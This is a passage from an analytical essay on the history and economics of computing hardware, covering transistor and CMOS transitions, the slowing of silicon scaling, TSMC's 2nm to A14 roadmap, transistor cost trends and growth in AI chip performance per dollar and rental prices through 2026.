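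By the end of the 1950s, transistors were both better and cheaper to use than tubes. IBM's 7090, a transistor version of its tube-based 709, was about six times as fast and rented for about half the price, a twelvefold gain in price-performance. The Air Force was among its first customers, using it for missile warning. This commercial reward came about twelve years after the transistor was invented, and telephone subscribers and taxpayers had paid much of the development cost.

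### Transistors to integrated circuits

When Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, individual transistors were still getting faster and cheaper, but connecting them had become difficult. A large computer contained tens of thousands of parts. Workers had to solder each one in place, and any joint could be faulty. Engineers called this the tyranny of numbers. The limit was on assembly, and integrated circuits still used transistors.

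The two companies paid for the inventions with their own money, but had few commercial customers for the result. In 1962 the US government bought essentially all the integrated circuits produced in the country, at an average of about $50 each. The two main programmes using them were the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer, which both needed small, light and reliable electronics and could afford the price. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2, and the government's share of purchases to less than 40%.

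Commercial computer makers adopted integrated circuits more slowly, because separate transistors were still cheaper and good enough for an ordinary business computer. IBM launched its System/360 family in 1964, three years after integrated circuits went on sale. It was built from separate transistors mounted on small ceramic modules, and it was a huge success.

Whether the move from individual transistors to integrated circuits counts as a replacement depends on how one defines the term. Nordhaus goes straight from transistors to microprocessors, with no separate stage for integrated circuits. Manufacturers kept the silicon, the transistors and much of the production process, and changed how many parts they made at once, which made the step much easier than the one from tubes to transistors.

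### Bipolar to CMOS

Kurzweil's list of five technologies leaves out the change from bipolar transistors to CMOS, which fits his argument better than most of the changes it includes. Until the 1990s, the fastest computers used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. The fastest bipolar circuits drew current even when they weren't switching. CMOS circuits use field-effect transistors in complementary pairs. When one of the pair is on, the other is off, so apart from leakage, current flows only while the circuit switches.

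Frank Wanlass at Fairchild invented CMOS in 1963. It was slow at first and took up more space than competing designs, so it went into products that needed to save power, including digital watches and battery-powered calculators. Military and aerospace customers provided some early demand, but the mass market was commercial. CMOS got faster every time its field-effect transistors shrank, and the scaling rules that Dennard's group had worked out at IBM applied to them.

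Bipolar computers meanwhile became very hard to cool. In IBM's mainframes of the 1980s, spring-loaded pistons pressed against each chip to carry the heat into a water-cooled plate. Packing in more circuits, or faster ones, required even more elaborate cooling. By the early 1990s IBM was losing billions of dollars, partly because its mainframe customers were switching to cheaper computers, and in 1994 it moved its large mainframes to CMOS.

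The new processors were several times slower than the best bipolar ones and took about four years to catch up. Meanwhile, Hitachi profited by selling faster machines that still used bipolar circuits. IBM's customers accepted the slower chips because they were much cheaper to buy, power and cool, and because several could share the work.

Companies switched to CMOS because it saved money. The old technology had reached a practical limit, and CMOS had matured for thirty years in other markets. Both technologies used silicon transistors, so CMOS could use the industry's silicon wafers, lithography and experience more easily than a device made of another material could have.

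### Successors that failed

A list of successful changes leaves out the technologies that were expected to replace silicon and did not, including three that received large investments.

From the 1960s until 1983, IBM worked on Josephson junctions, superconducting switches cooled to about four degrees above absolute zero, with some support from the US National Security Agency. The junctions could switch in trillionths of a second while giving off very little heat. But early versions tended to fail after repeated cooling and warming, and the circuits had to be reset after each operation, which wasted much of their speed. The team also struggled to make a fast enough memory chip. IBM cancelled the main project when it concluded that the finished computer would not be far enough ahead of competing silicon machines. By Nordhaus's rates, ordinary computing had become about fifty times cheaper in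 the fourteen years before the cancellation.

Gallium arsenide looked like an easier step because it is a semiconductor, like silicon, and electrons move through it several times more readily. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose it for his Cray-3. His company installed one machine at a research centre in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995 without selling a Cray-3.

Gallium arsenide had two disadvantages that its faster electrons did not make up for. Unlike silicon, it does not grow an excellent insulator when heated in oxygen, which made it hard to build anything like CMOS. Its wafers were also smaller, more brittle and more expensive, so each chip held far fewer transistors and signals lost time travelling between chips. In Nordhaus's series, price-performance rose nearly 400-fold during the eight years before the Cray-3 was delivered. The series mostly covers small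 computers, but other companies were starting to combine the processors from those machines into cheap supercomputers. Gallium arsenide later had a large market in the radio circuits of mobile phones.

Magnetic bubble memory, invented at Bell Labs in the 1960s, stored each bit as a tiny magnetised spot in a thin film and moved the spots past a detector. It had no mechanical parts and kept its data without power, and in the late 1970s several large chipmakers expected it to replace disks. Most of them abandoned it in 1981. Bits had to pass the detector one after another, which made the memory much slower than silicon memory chips. The price of those chips was falling quickly, and magnetic disks remained cheaper for bulk storage. Bubble memory kept a small market in rugged equipment, much of which later switched to silicon flash memory.

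These failures are consistent with the replacement argument, which implies that challengers will lose while silicon is still improving rapidly. But slower progress in silicon would not have made Josephson memory chips work or solved gallium arsenide's lack of a good natural insulator.

### How many changes fit

If technologies are replaced once they can't improve much further, progress should slow before each change. In Nordhaus's data, it slows clearly only once after the Second World War, between 1975 and 1985, shortly before CMOS took over most of computing. Even this slowdown may be a coincidence, because personal computers displaced larger machines in his sample during the same years. The smaller slowdowns around the arrival of transistors and integrated circuits are well within the statistical error.

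Only the move from bipolar to CMOS chips fits fairly well the pattern in which a technology reaches its limit and a profitable replacement follows. The move from tubes to transistors partly fits. The limit of tubes was foreseeable and transistors eventually became profitable, but the transistor was invented long before tube computers stopped improving, and it received heavy public support. Tubes overtook relays almost as soon as people started building computers with relays. Integrated circuits solved a wiring problem, and their first market was missiles and spacecraft.

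Of the four changes, one is a clear case and one is a partial case, and the clear case stayed within silicon. In all four, the successor worked, at least in a laboratory, before the old technology stopped improving. In three, governments bought the successor while it was too expensive for most commercial customers.

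## Which parts of transistor scaling have stopped

According to the replacement argument, a successor will emerge once silicon can no longer improve. Silicon has already stopped improving in some ways and slowed in others. Supply voltages and clock speeds mostly stopped improving around 2005. Transistors still get smaller, but at the current pace their density takes about ten years to double instead of two. The memory cells beside them have been the same size since 2020. Cost per transistor has nearly stopped falling, and people disagree about whether the slowdown began at 28nm, which TSMC introduced in 2011, or several generations later.

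### Voltage and clock speed

Supply voltages fell from 5 volts around 1990 to a little over 1 volt by the early 2000s. Switching energy is proportional to the voltage squared, so a fivefold cut in voltage reduces it by a factor of 25. Voltages then almost stopped falling, and most processors today run on a little under 1 volt.

The obstacle is leakage. When a transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel holds back the electrons in the source. Heat gives those electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The share that do is proportional to e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the height of the barrier, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. One volt on the gate can change the barrier by at most one electronvolt. To change the current tenfold, the gate voltage therefore has to change by at least

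(k_B × T / q) × ln 10

where q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is 25.9 millivolts × 2.303, or about 60 millivolts. At 100°C, which a busy chip can approach, it is 74 millivolts. The size of the transistor does not appear in the formula, so shrinking doesn't help.

Suppose a transistor turns on at 300 millivolts. With no voltage on its gate, it passes 10^(300/60), or 100,000, times less current than it does at 300 millivolts. One generation of Dennard scaling divides voltages by 1.4, which lowers the turn-on voltage to 214 millivolts and raises the leakage 27-fold. After a second generation, the leakage is 280 times the original. Transistors leak even when they aren't switching, so the leakage soon uses more power than the lower voltage saves.

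Designers could instead lower the supply voltage and leave the turn-on voltage alone. But this makes the transistor slower instead of faster, because the current through a transistor that is on depends on how far the supply exceeds the turn-on voltage. With a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt turn-on, the difference is 0.7 volts. Dividing the supply by 1.4 reduces the difference to 0.41 volts, but Dennard scaling requires 0.5. Dividing it by 1.4 again leaves 0.21 volts, but Dennard scaling requires 0.36.

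No compromise could have kept the trend in supply voltage going for long. If the voltage had fallen by a factor of 1.4 every two years from 5 volts in 1990, it would now be about 12 millivolts, which is too little to even double the current through a transistor.

Electrons also leaked through the gate's insulator, which was little more than a nanometre thick by the early 2000s. They could tunnel through it, and the leakage grew exponentially as the insulator got thinner. Engineers solved this problem with an insulator based on hafnium, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the channel. Intel began selling chips with this kind of insulator in 2007. But a better insulator can't remove the 60-millivolt limit, which applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier to electrons with thermal energy.

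Clock speeds levelled off soon after voltages did. Intel's 486 ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 150 times as fast. Intel then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. The fastest desktop processors now reach a little over 6 gigahertz for short periods, a gain of about 60% in two decades.

Clock speeds stopped rising mainly because of heat. Designers had been raising them faster than Dennard scaling allowed, and by the mid-2000s the hottest processors gave off around 100 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 70 for the filament of a 60-watt light bulb. Once the voltage stopped falling, another generation of smaller and faster transistors would nearly have doubled the processors' heat per square centimetre.

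Manufacturers held the clock speed roughly steady and used the extra transistors to add processor cores. Two cores running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and slower circuits can run on a lower voltage. If the voltage is 30% lower, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.49 times the power. This saving requires work that can be split between cores. It is also limited because circuits slow down sharply as the supply voltage approaches the transistors' turn-on voltage.

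### How density kept rising

Shortening a transistor's channel brings the drain closer to the source. The drain's electric field then reaches under the gate and lowers the barrier that blocks current, so the transistor leaks more when it should be off. Manufacturers dealt with this by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In a finFET, which Intel brought to market in 2012, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. This gave the gate tighter control over the channel, which allowed a small further cut in voltage.

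Fins also save space. The current a transistor can carry depends on the width of its channel, and most of a fin's channel width runs up its sides. A fin 50 nanometres tall and 7 thick has 107 nanometres of channel width along its two sides and top, but takes up much less width than that on the surface of the chip.

According to TechSpot, TSMC's 2nm process is its first to use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets and the gate completely encloses each one. Designers can also choose how wide to make the sheets, whereas a fin-based transistor must have a whole number of fins.

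The next problem was printing the patterns. The closest spacing of parallel lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best machines using 193-nanometre ultraviolet light have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of 71 nanometres, about twice the wire spacing at the 5nm node.

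Manufacturers first got below the limit by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. They also learned to double the lines after printing, by coating the sides of each line with a thin film and then removing the line, which leaves two narrower lines in its place. Doing this twice gives four. Both methods add steps, and therefore cost, to every layer that needs them.

Extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives them a resolution limit of about 20 nanometres. The industry once expected to use them at the 65nm node, but they didn't reach large-scale production until 2019, for 7nm chips. A newer version with an aperture of 0.55 lowers the limit to about 12 nanometres. In *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei says the company plans to adopt the newer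 version in 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

Finer printing accounts for only part of the increase in density. In the 2010s, the spacing of features shrank by about 20% every two years, which alone would have raised density by 56%, but the density of logic transistors nearly doubled in the same interval. The rest came from fins and from tighter layouts, such as putting a transistor's electrical contact on top of the gate instead of beside it. Designers can make each such saving only once.

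Manufacturers have most recently found space to save in the wiring. Signal and power wires have both run through the metal layers on the front of the chip, where they share limited space. Moving the power wires to the back leaves more room for the signal wires. The factory builds the transistors and signal wires, bonds the wafer face down to another wafer, grinds away most of the silicon from the back, and adds the power wires there.

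The power wires can then be thicker and shorter, which matters most in large AI chips. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. At that current, a resistance of 40 millionths of an ohm in the power wires lowers the voltage reaching the transistors by 50 millivolts. To make up for this, the supply voltage has to be about 6% higher, which raises the chip's power by about 13%.

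### The 2nm, A16 and A14 generations

TSMC calls its basic 2nm process N2 and an improved version N2P. A16 is N2P with power delivered from the back of the chip. A14 is the next full generation and uses a second version of the gate-all-around transistor. The speed and power figures in the table are alternatives, so a designer can get either one in full or part of each.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Status in early December 2026 |
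|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E, a 3nm process | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 15% higher; up to 20% for logic alone | In volume production since late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | Up to 10% higher | Ready for production, with volume due around the end of the year |
| A14, 2025 target | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | About 20% higher | Trial production due in 2027, volume in 2028 |
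| A14, latest figures | N2P | Up to 14% higher | Up to 23% lower | 28% higher for SRAM | As above |

These are TSMC's own figures, taken from Tom's Hardware for N2 and directly from TSMC for A16. TSMC announced the first set for A14 in 2025, and Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported the newer speed and power figures in November. The newer figures compare A14 with N2P, which is already better than N2, so the smaller power saving doesn't mean that A14 has got worse.

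TSMC's 2nm process, N2, still brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for 3nm and 28% for 5nm, according to 张. TSMC expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027. It is also building three more 3nm factories, although it normally stops adding capacity for a process after reaching its target.

A16 will have a narrower market because, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), it takes extra design work and mainly benefits large, power-hungry chips, which for now means AI chips. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, and Apple is rumoured to be skipping it. The first chips should appear about a year after volume production starts, which may be why Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* puts the launch in 2027. TSMC expects most other customers to stay on N2P, then move to N2U, a final 2nm version due in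 2028, and then to A14. N2U offers about 4% more speed or 10% less power than N2P.

If density rises by 20% between N2 in late 2025 and A14 in 2028, it will be doubling about every nine or ten years, compared with every two years at Moore's revised rate. Even if A14's gains turn out somewhat larger, density scaling has slowed by a factor of four or five.

Energy efficiency is holding up better. A power saving of 25% to 30% at the same speed means that a joule does 33% to 43% more work. With ideal Dennard scaling, a joule would have done 2.7 times as much work after each generation. TSMC's longest-range promise is for A12, a version of A14 with power delivered from the back of the chip, due in 2029. IT之家 reports a target of 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P, a 3nm process that went into production about five years earlier. That would be an improvement of 18% a year, or a doubling about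 every four years.

### Memory cells

According to SemiWiki, TSMC's density figures assume a chip whose area is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuitry, such as the parts that send signals off the chip. These three types of circuit shrink at different rates. If logic became twice as dense and nothing else changed, the chip would shrink by only 25%, and SRAM would take up 40% of what remained. Shrinking the logic alone could never reduce the chip's area by more than half.

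SRAM has been the main disappointment. TSMC's smallest cell has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres since 2020. In earlier decades, cell area shrank by about 35% every two years, which would bring TSMC's cell below 0.004 square micrometres by 2028.

An SRAM cell is hard to shrink because it depends on a balance between its transistors. Four hold the bit by keeping each other on or off, and the other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. These two have to be strong enough to change the bit during a write, but not so strong that a read changes it by accident. Small transistors vary more from one another, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells can tolerate very few bad ones. Many of the layout changes that shrank logic weren't available for SRAM either. For example, designers could make a logic circuit smaller by using fewer fins per transistor, but transistors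 in the densest memory cells already had only one fin each.

SRAM cells may start shrinking again with TSMC's A14 process. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* cites a reported target of less than 0.017 square micrometres per cell, at least 19% smaller than today's cells. TSMC itself has announced that A14 will fit 48 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre, 1.28 times as many as N2P.

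The two figures are consistent. Dividing 48 megabits per square millimetre by 1.28 gives 37.5 for N2P. At 0.021 square micrometres each, N2P's cells would cover about 79% of the area, and the circuits that read and write them would take up the rest. At 48 megabits per square millimetre, cells of 0.017 square micrometres would cover about 82%. If the reported cell size is right, most of the improvement comes from the smaller cell rather than from fitting the surrounding circuits into less space, and it would still be a small gain for eight years of work.

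Memory can also improve without shrinking much. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) reports that TSMC's head of memory design expects A14's SRAM to move 38% more data per unit of area than N2P's and be 24% more energy-efficient.

### When cost per transistor stopped falling

Whether a denser process makes transistors cheaper depends on the price of the wafer:

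cost per transistor = wafer price / (chips per wafer × transistors per chip × yield)

A hypothetical $10,000 wafer holds 500 chips with 10 billion transistors each, and 80% of the chips work. A new process increases density by a factor of 1.6, so a chip of the same size holds 16 billion transistors.

| | Wafer price | Transistors per chip | Yield | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
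| Old process | $10,000 | 10 billion | 80% | $2.50 |
| New process, wafer price up 1.6 times | $16,000 | 16 billion | 80% | $2.50 |
| The same, before yields improve | $16,000 | 16 billion | 60% | $3.33 |
| New process, wafer price up 1.3 times | $13,000 | 16 billion | 80% | $2.03 |

In the second row, the higher price cancels the whole gain in density. In 2014, Zvi Or-Bach argued that this had already happened and that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28nm. He runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways of stacking circuits, so he stood to benefit commercially if ordinary shrinking ended.

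Google's Milind Shah made the same claim at a leading chip conference in December 2023. He said the usual 30% fall in transistor cost per generation had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes his chart, in which the cost of 100 million transistors stays level or rises after 28nm. If the cost had kept falling by 30% a generation through 16nm, 10nm, 7nm, 5nm and 3nm, a transistor would cost about a sixth as much as it does on Shah's chart.

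Greg Yeric, a researcher at the chip designer ARM, had objected to such charts in 2015. According to *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan 2016), he traced all the graphs of rising transistor costs to a single report from the consultancy IBS. The report relied on a model, because contract manufacturers don't publish their prices and Intel keeps its wafer costs secret. Yeric also thought that people who predict the end of Moore's law put too much weight on early data from a new process and underestimate how far yields improve with experience. The third row of the table shows how large that mistake can be.

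In Yeric's own estimates, cost per transistor was still falling well for a chip that sells 100 million units, but the trend was much flatter for one that sells 300,000. The difference comes mostly from design and the set of masks, which cost the same however many chips the customer sells. Estimates of the cost of designing a large 10nm chip range from $100 million to $300 million. At the top of that range, design adds $3 to each of 100 million chips but $1,000 to each of 300,000.

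Yeric spoke eight years before Shah, so his objection can't settle whether Shah's chart was right. Google buys many chips and may know what they really cost, but Or-Bach does not explain where Shah's numbers came from.

Other estimates suggest that transistor costs fell for longer. According to Intel, the cost of a given area of finished silicon rose by about 15% per generation after 130nm, and by 30% to 35% per generation after 22nm. Because density nearly doubled each time, a transistor would still have become about a third cheaper per generation. Intel had good reason to present its progress favourably, however. Its 10nm process then arrived about three years late, which slowed the annual decline in cost.

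In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated TSMC's wafer prices, partly from the company's accounts, at about $2,900 for 28nm, $9,300 for 7nm and $17,000 for 5nm. They then calculated the price of a fixed number of transistors, enough for one large processor, as $453 at 28nm, $233 at 7nm and $238 at 5nm. On these figures, cost per transistor halved between 2011 and 2018, a fall of about 9% a year, and then stopped falling.

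Khan and Mann's estimate also comes from a model, and it isn't accurate enough to prove Shah wrong. But even in the more optimistic of these two accounts, the cost decline slowed after 28nm to less than half its old rate of 20% to 30% a year, and ended by 5nm. *Defying Moore* estimates a 4% saving from 5nm to 3nm, which is consistent with that. A circuit that takes up 36% less area but costs only 4% less must be on a wafer that costs about 50% more.

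### Wafer prices in 2026

TSMC still doesn't publish a price list, but press reports have commonly put a 2nm wafer at about $30,000, which is 1.8 times Khan and Mann's estimate for 5nm. Two generations of shrinking have increased density by roughly the same factor, so a transistor costs about what it did in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The reports come from unnamed people in the industry, and large customers negotiate their own prices, so this is only a rough check.

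Prices are about to rise further. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC will charge 5% to 10% more from next year, depending on the process. The increase covers older processes such as 28nm as well as those more advanced than 7nm, though it is unclear whether 2nm is included. By late November, IT之家 was reporting expectations of up to 20%. A TSMC spokesperson called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and the company cites expensive materials and equipment and its new factories abroad among its reasons.

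A price increase at 28nm is a bad sign for anyone waiting for cheaper transistors. Factories normally get cheaper to run as a process ages, because yields improve and the company has already written off the equipment. Customers who stay with this 15-year-old process will now pay more for the same transistors. A14 is 20% denser than 2nm, so its transistors will be cheaper only if a wafer costs less than 20% more.

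Demand for AI chips has widened the gap between price and manufacturing cost, though. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 46% in 2019 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, even though starting up 2nm production had lowered it slightly. At the 2019 margin, the same wafers would sell for 38% less. Stronger competition could therefore make transistors cheaper without any technical progress, but that kind of saving can't be repeated every two years.

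## What a dollar of AI chips buys, as measured

The cost of a transistor has hardly fallen since the 5nm process, but AI chips still offer more computation per dollar with each generation. Estimates of the growth rate run from about 30% to 49% a year, depending on the chips, number formats and prices used. These estimates use purchase prices, but renting chips became much more expensive in 2026.

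### Epoch AI's spending-weighted series

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year covers chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of i sold)

where the sums run over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. This is the total computing power sold divided by the total money spent, so each chip counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it.

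Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, as does a chip that performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. The 49% annual growth rate comes from fitting an exponential to all twelve quarters and has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year, because the fitted line starts well below the actual figure for early 2023.

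The table shows averages calculated from Epoch AI's data. Performance per dollar is given as a multiple of that of an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Share spent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
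| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Average price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the last quarter most of them had switched, and the average rose by only about 2% that quarter.

The method makes growth look especially uneven. Epoch AI keeps each chip's price fixed over time, except for the H100 and the closely related H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Apart from that price change and inflation, the average can rise only when buyers switch chips, and some switches are unrelated to technical progress. Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 11% of spending in early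 2025, but its sales had stopped by the end of the year. Without the H20, the average for the first quarter of 2025 would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60.

Bit-operations are also a less reliable measure for the newest chips. Halving the number of bits used for each value usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves its bit-operations score unchanged. But Nvidia's B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast at four bits as at eight, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Its score is therefore about 55% higher at four bits.

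Epoch AI seems to use the four-bit speed for the GB300, which belongs to the same generation, since only that speed makes it about 200 times as powerful as the P100. At eight bits, the GB300 would offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar instead of 2.33 times. It would then rank below its predecessor, the GB200, which offers 1.76 times. Using the eight-bit speed would also lower the fitted growth rate for the whole series from 49% to about 40%.

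### Why the growth rates differ

Earlier estimates were lower. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once) released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of 32-bit operations per second a dollar bought had doubled every 2.46 years. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gave a similar rate for Epoch AI's trend by release date. The prices in that trend are one-eighth of the cost of a server with eight leading GPUs, so they include the server and the connections between chips.

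Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers 51 chips, including many gaming cards. In Steven Ponce's chart of the data, the best performance per dollar rose about a hundredfold, from roughly 500 million 32-bit operations per second in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 but could not find launch prices for all of them.

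| Series | Period | Performance counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–21 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Our World in Data, best chips | 2008–22 | 32-bit | about 37% | 2.2 years |
| Rahman, by release date | To 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–25 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–25 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
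| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 2023–25 | Bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 years |

The choice of numerical precision affects measured progress most for recent chips. Epoch AI lists the H200 at 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, at 80 trillion. The newer chip is only 19% faster by this measure and costs considerably more, so a dollar spent on it buys less 32-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's series ends in December 2023, before Blackwell. If it continued at the same precision, it would show little or none of the growth that dominates Epoch AI's recent series.

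The 32-bit figures are too pessimistic for AI developers, who mostly use shorter numbers, but may be too optimistic for scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat tensor cores, the special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI tracks them separately and finds that the speed of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic grows by 36% a year, before taking price into account. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core speed once a chip has tensor cores, and get 62%. Their approach is closer to what an AI developer gets from a new chip, but part of the growth it measures comes from a one-off change in what the chip is built to do.

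The measured rate of improvement depends on which chips are counted, even at a fixed precision. Earlier studies of 32-bit GPU performance per dollar found doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs common in machine learning, but every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate came partly from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, and preferred an estimate of about 2.5 years.

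Inflation explains only a few percentage points of the difference. Without adjusting for it, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted prices, so their 41% would be about 44% in constant dollars. That is well within Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66%, so the recent series is not good evidence that price-performance has started growing faster. The recent series also covers only three years and one major change of chip generation.

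### Costs and selling prices

According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar in late 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.38 times, compared with 2.33 times for Nvidia's GB300.

These figures are based on different kinds of price. Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch AI uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay the companies that help make them. Google's v6e has a slightly lower rated speed than Nvidia's H100, but it offers far more performance per dollar because Epoch AI's numbers imply that Google pays only about $4,000 for one.

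Nvidia's gross margin was around 75% in late 2025. If the GB300 had the same margin, it cost Nvidia about a quarter of its selling price to make. At that cost, the GB300 would offer about nine times the H100's performance per dollar, more than the v6e. So Google's advantage may come entirely from not paying Nvidia's profit margin, rather than from a better chip.

The distinction also affects the trend. In Epoch AI's series, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much computation when spent on the v6e as on the GB300, so shifting spending to the v6e raises computation per dollar even if neither chip improves. Google's chips are gaining market share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling them to other companies, which will pay more than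 Google does and so get less computation per dollar than the current figures suggest.

### Peak and delivered performance

A program reaches the peak speeds in these series only if the chip's memory can supply data fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the data a GPU can move to and from its memory each second, per dollar, grew by less than 8% a year. At that rate, it doubles in about nine years, compared with two years for 16-bit arithmetic.

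Some programs therefore gain little from newer chips. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) describes a test of database queries on rented machines with eight GPUs each, either H100s or A100s, the previous generation. The H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is more than three times the A100's, but the H100 machine ran the queries only about 1.7 times as fast. It cost three times as much per hour, so the A100 machine answered 1.72 times as many queries per dollar.

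But peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI has started an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips when they run AI models. By this measure, total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but the gap suggests that newer chips suit this work better than their arithmetic speeds imply.

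### Rental prices and the trend in 2026

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour. A $26,000 H100 costs $0.74 an hour if its price is spread over four years of continuous use. The rent also has to cover the rest of the server, electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and it rises when chips are scarce.

GPU rents were falling until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Most people in the market expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

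Instead, the typical one-year price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Demand had jumped, partly because of AI agents and image and video generation. Higher memory prices had also made new servers more expensive, and some operators delayed buying them.

Rents for newer chips rose even faster. The investor Tunguz reported that an hour on a B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, on an index run by the trading platform Ornn. By 7 September, Ornn's figure had reached $6.75, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A dollar then rented about a third as much time on a B200 as it had six months earlier. The H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, as companies that could not get enough newer chips turned to older ones.

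At those September prices, the B200 cost just over twice as much to rent as the H100. It is about 2.3 times as fast at eight bits, so it offered only about 10% more peak performance per rental dollar. In Epoch AI's purchase data, the closely related GB200 offers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100.

Some purchase prices from 2026 also show a small advantage. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a retailer's quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites price guides that put a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 in August, which makes the B200 system 1.9 to 2.4 times as expensive. This evidence is weak because it rests on one quote and second-hand estimates, and large customers usually pay less.

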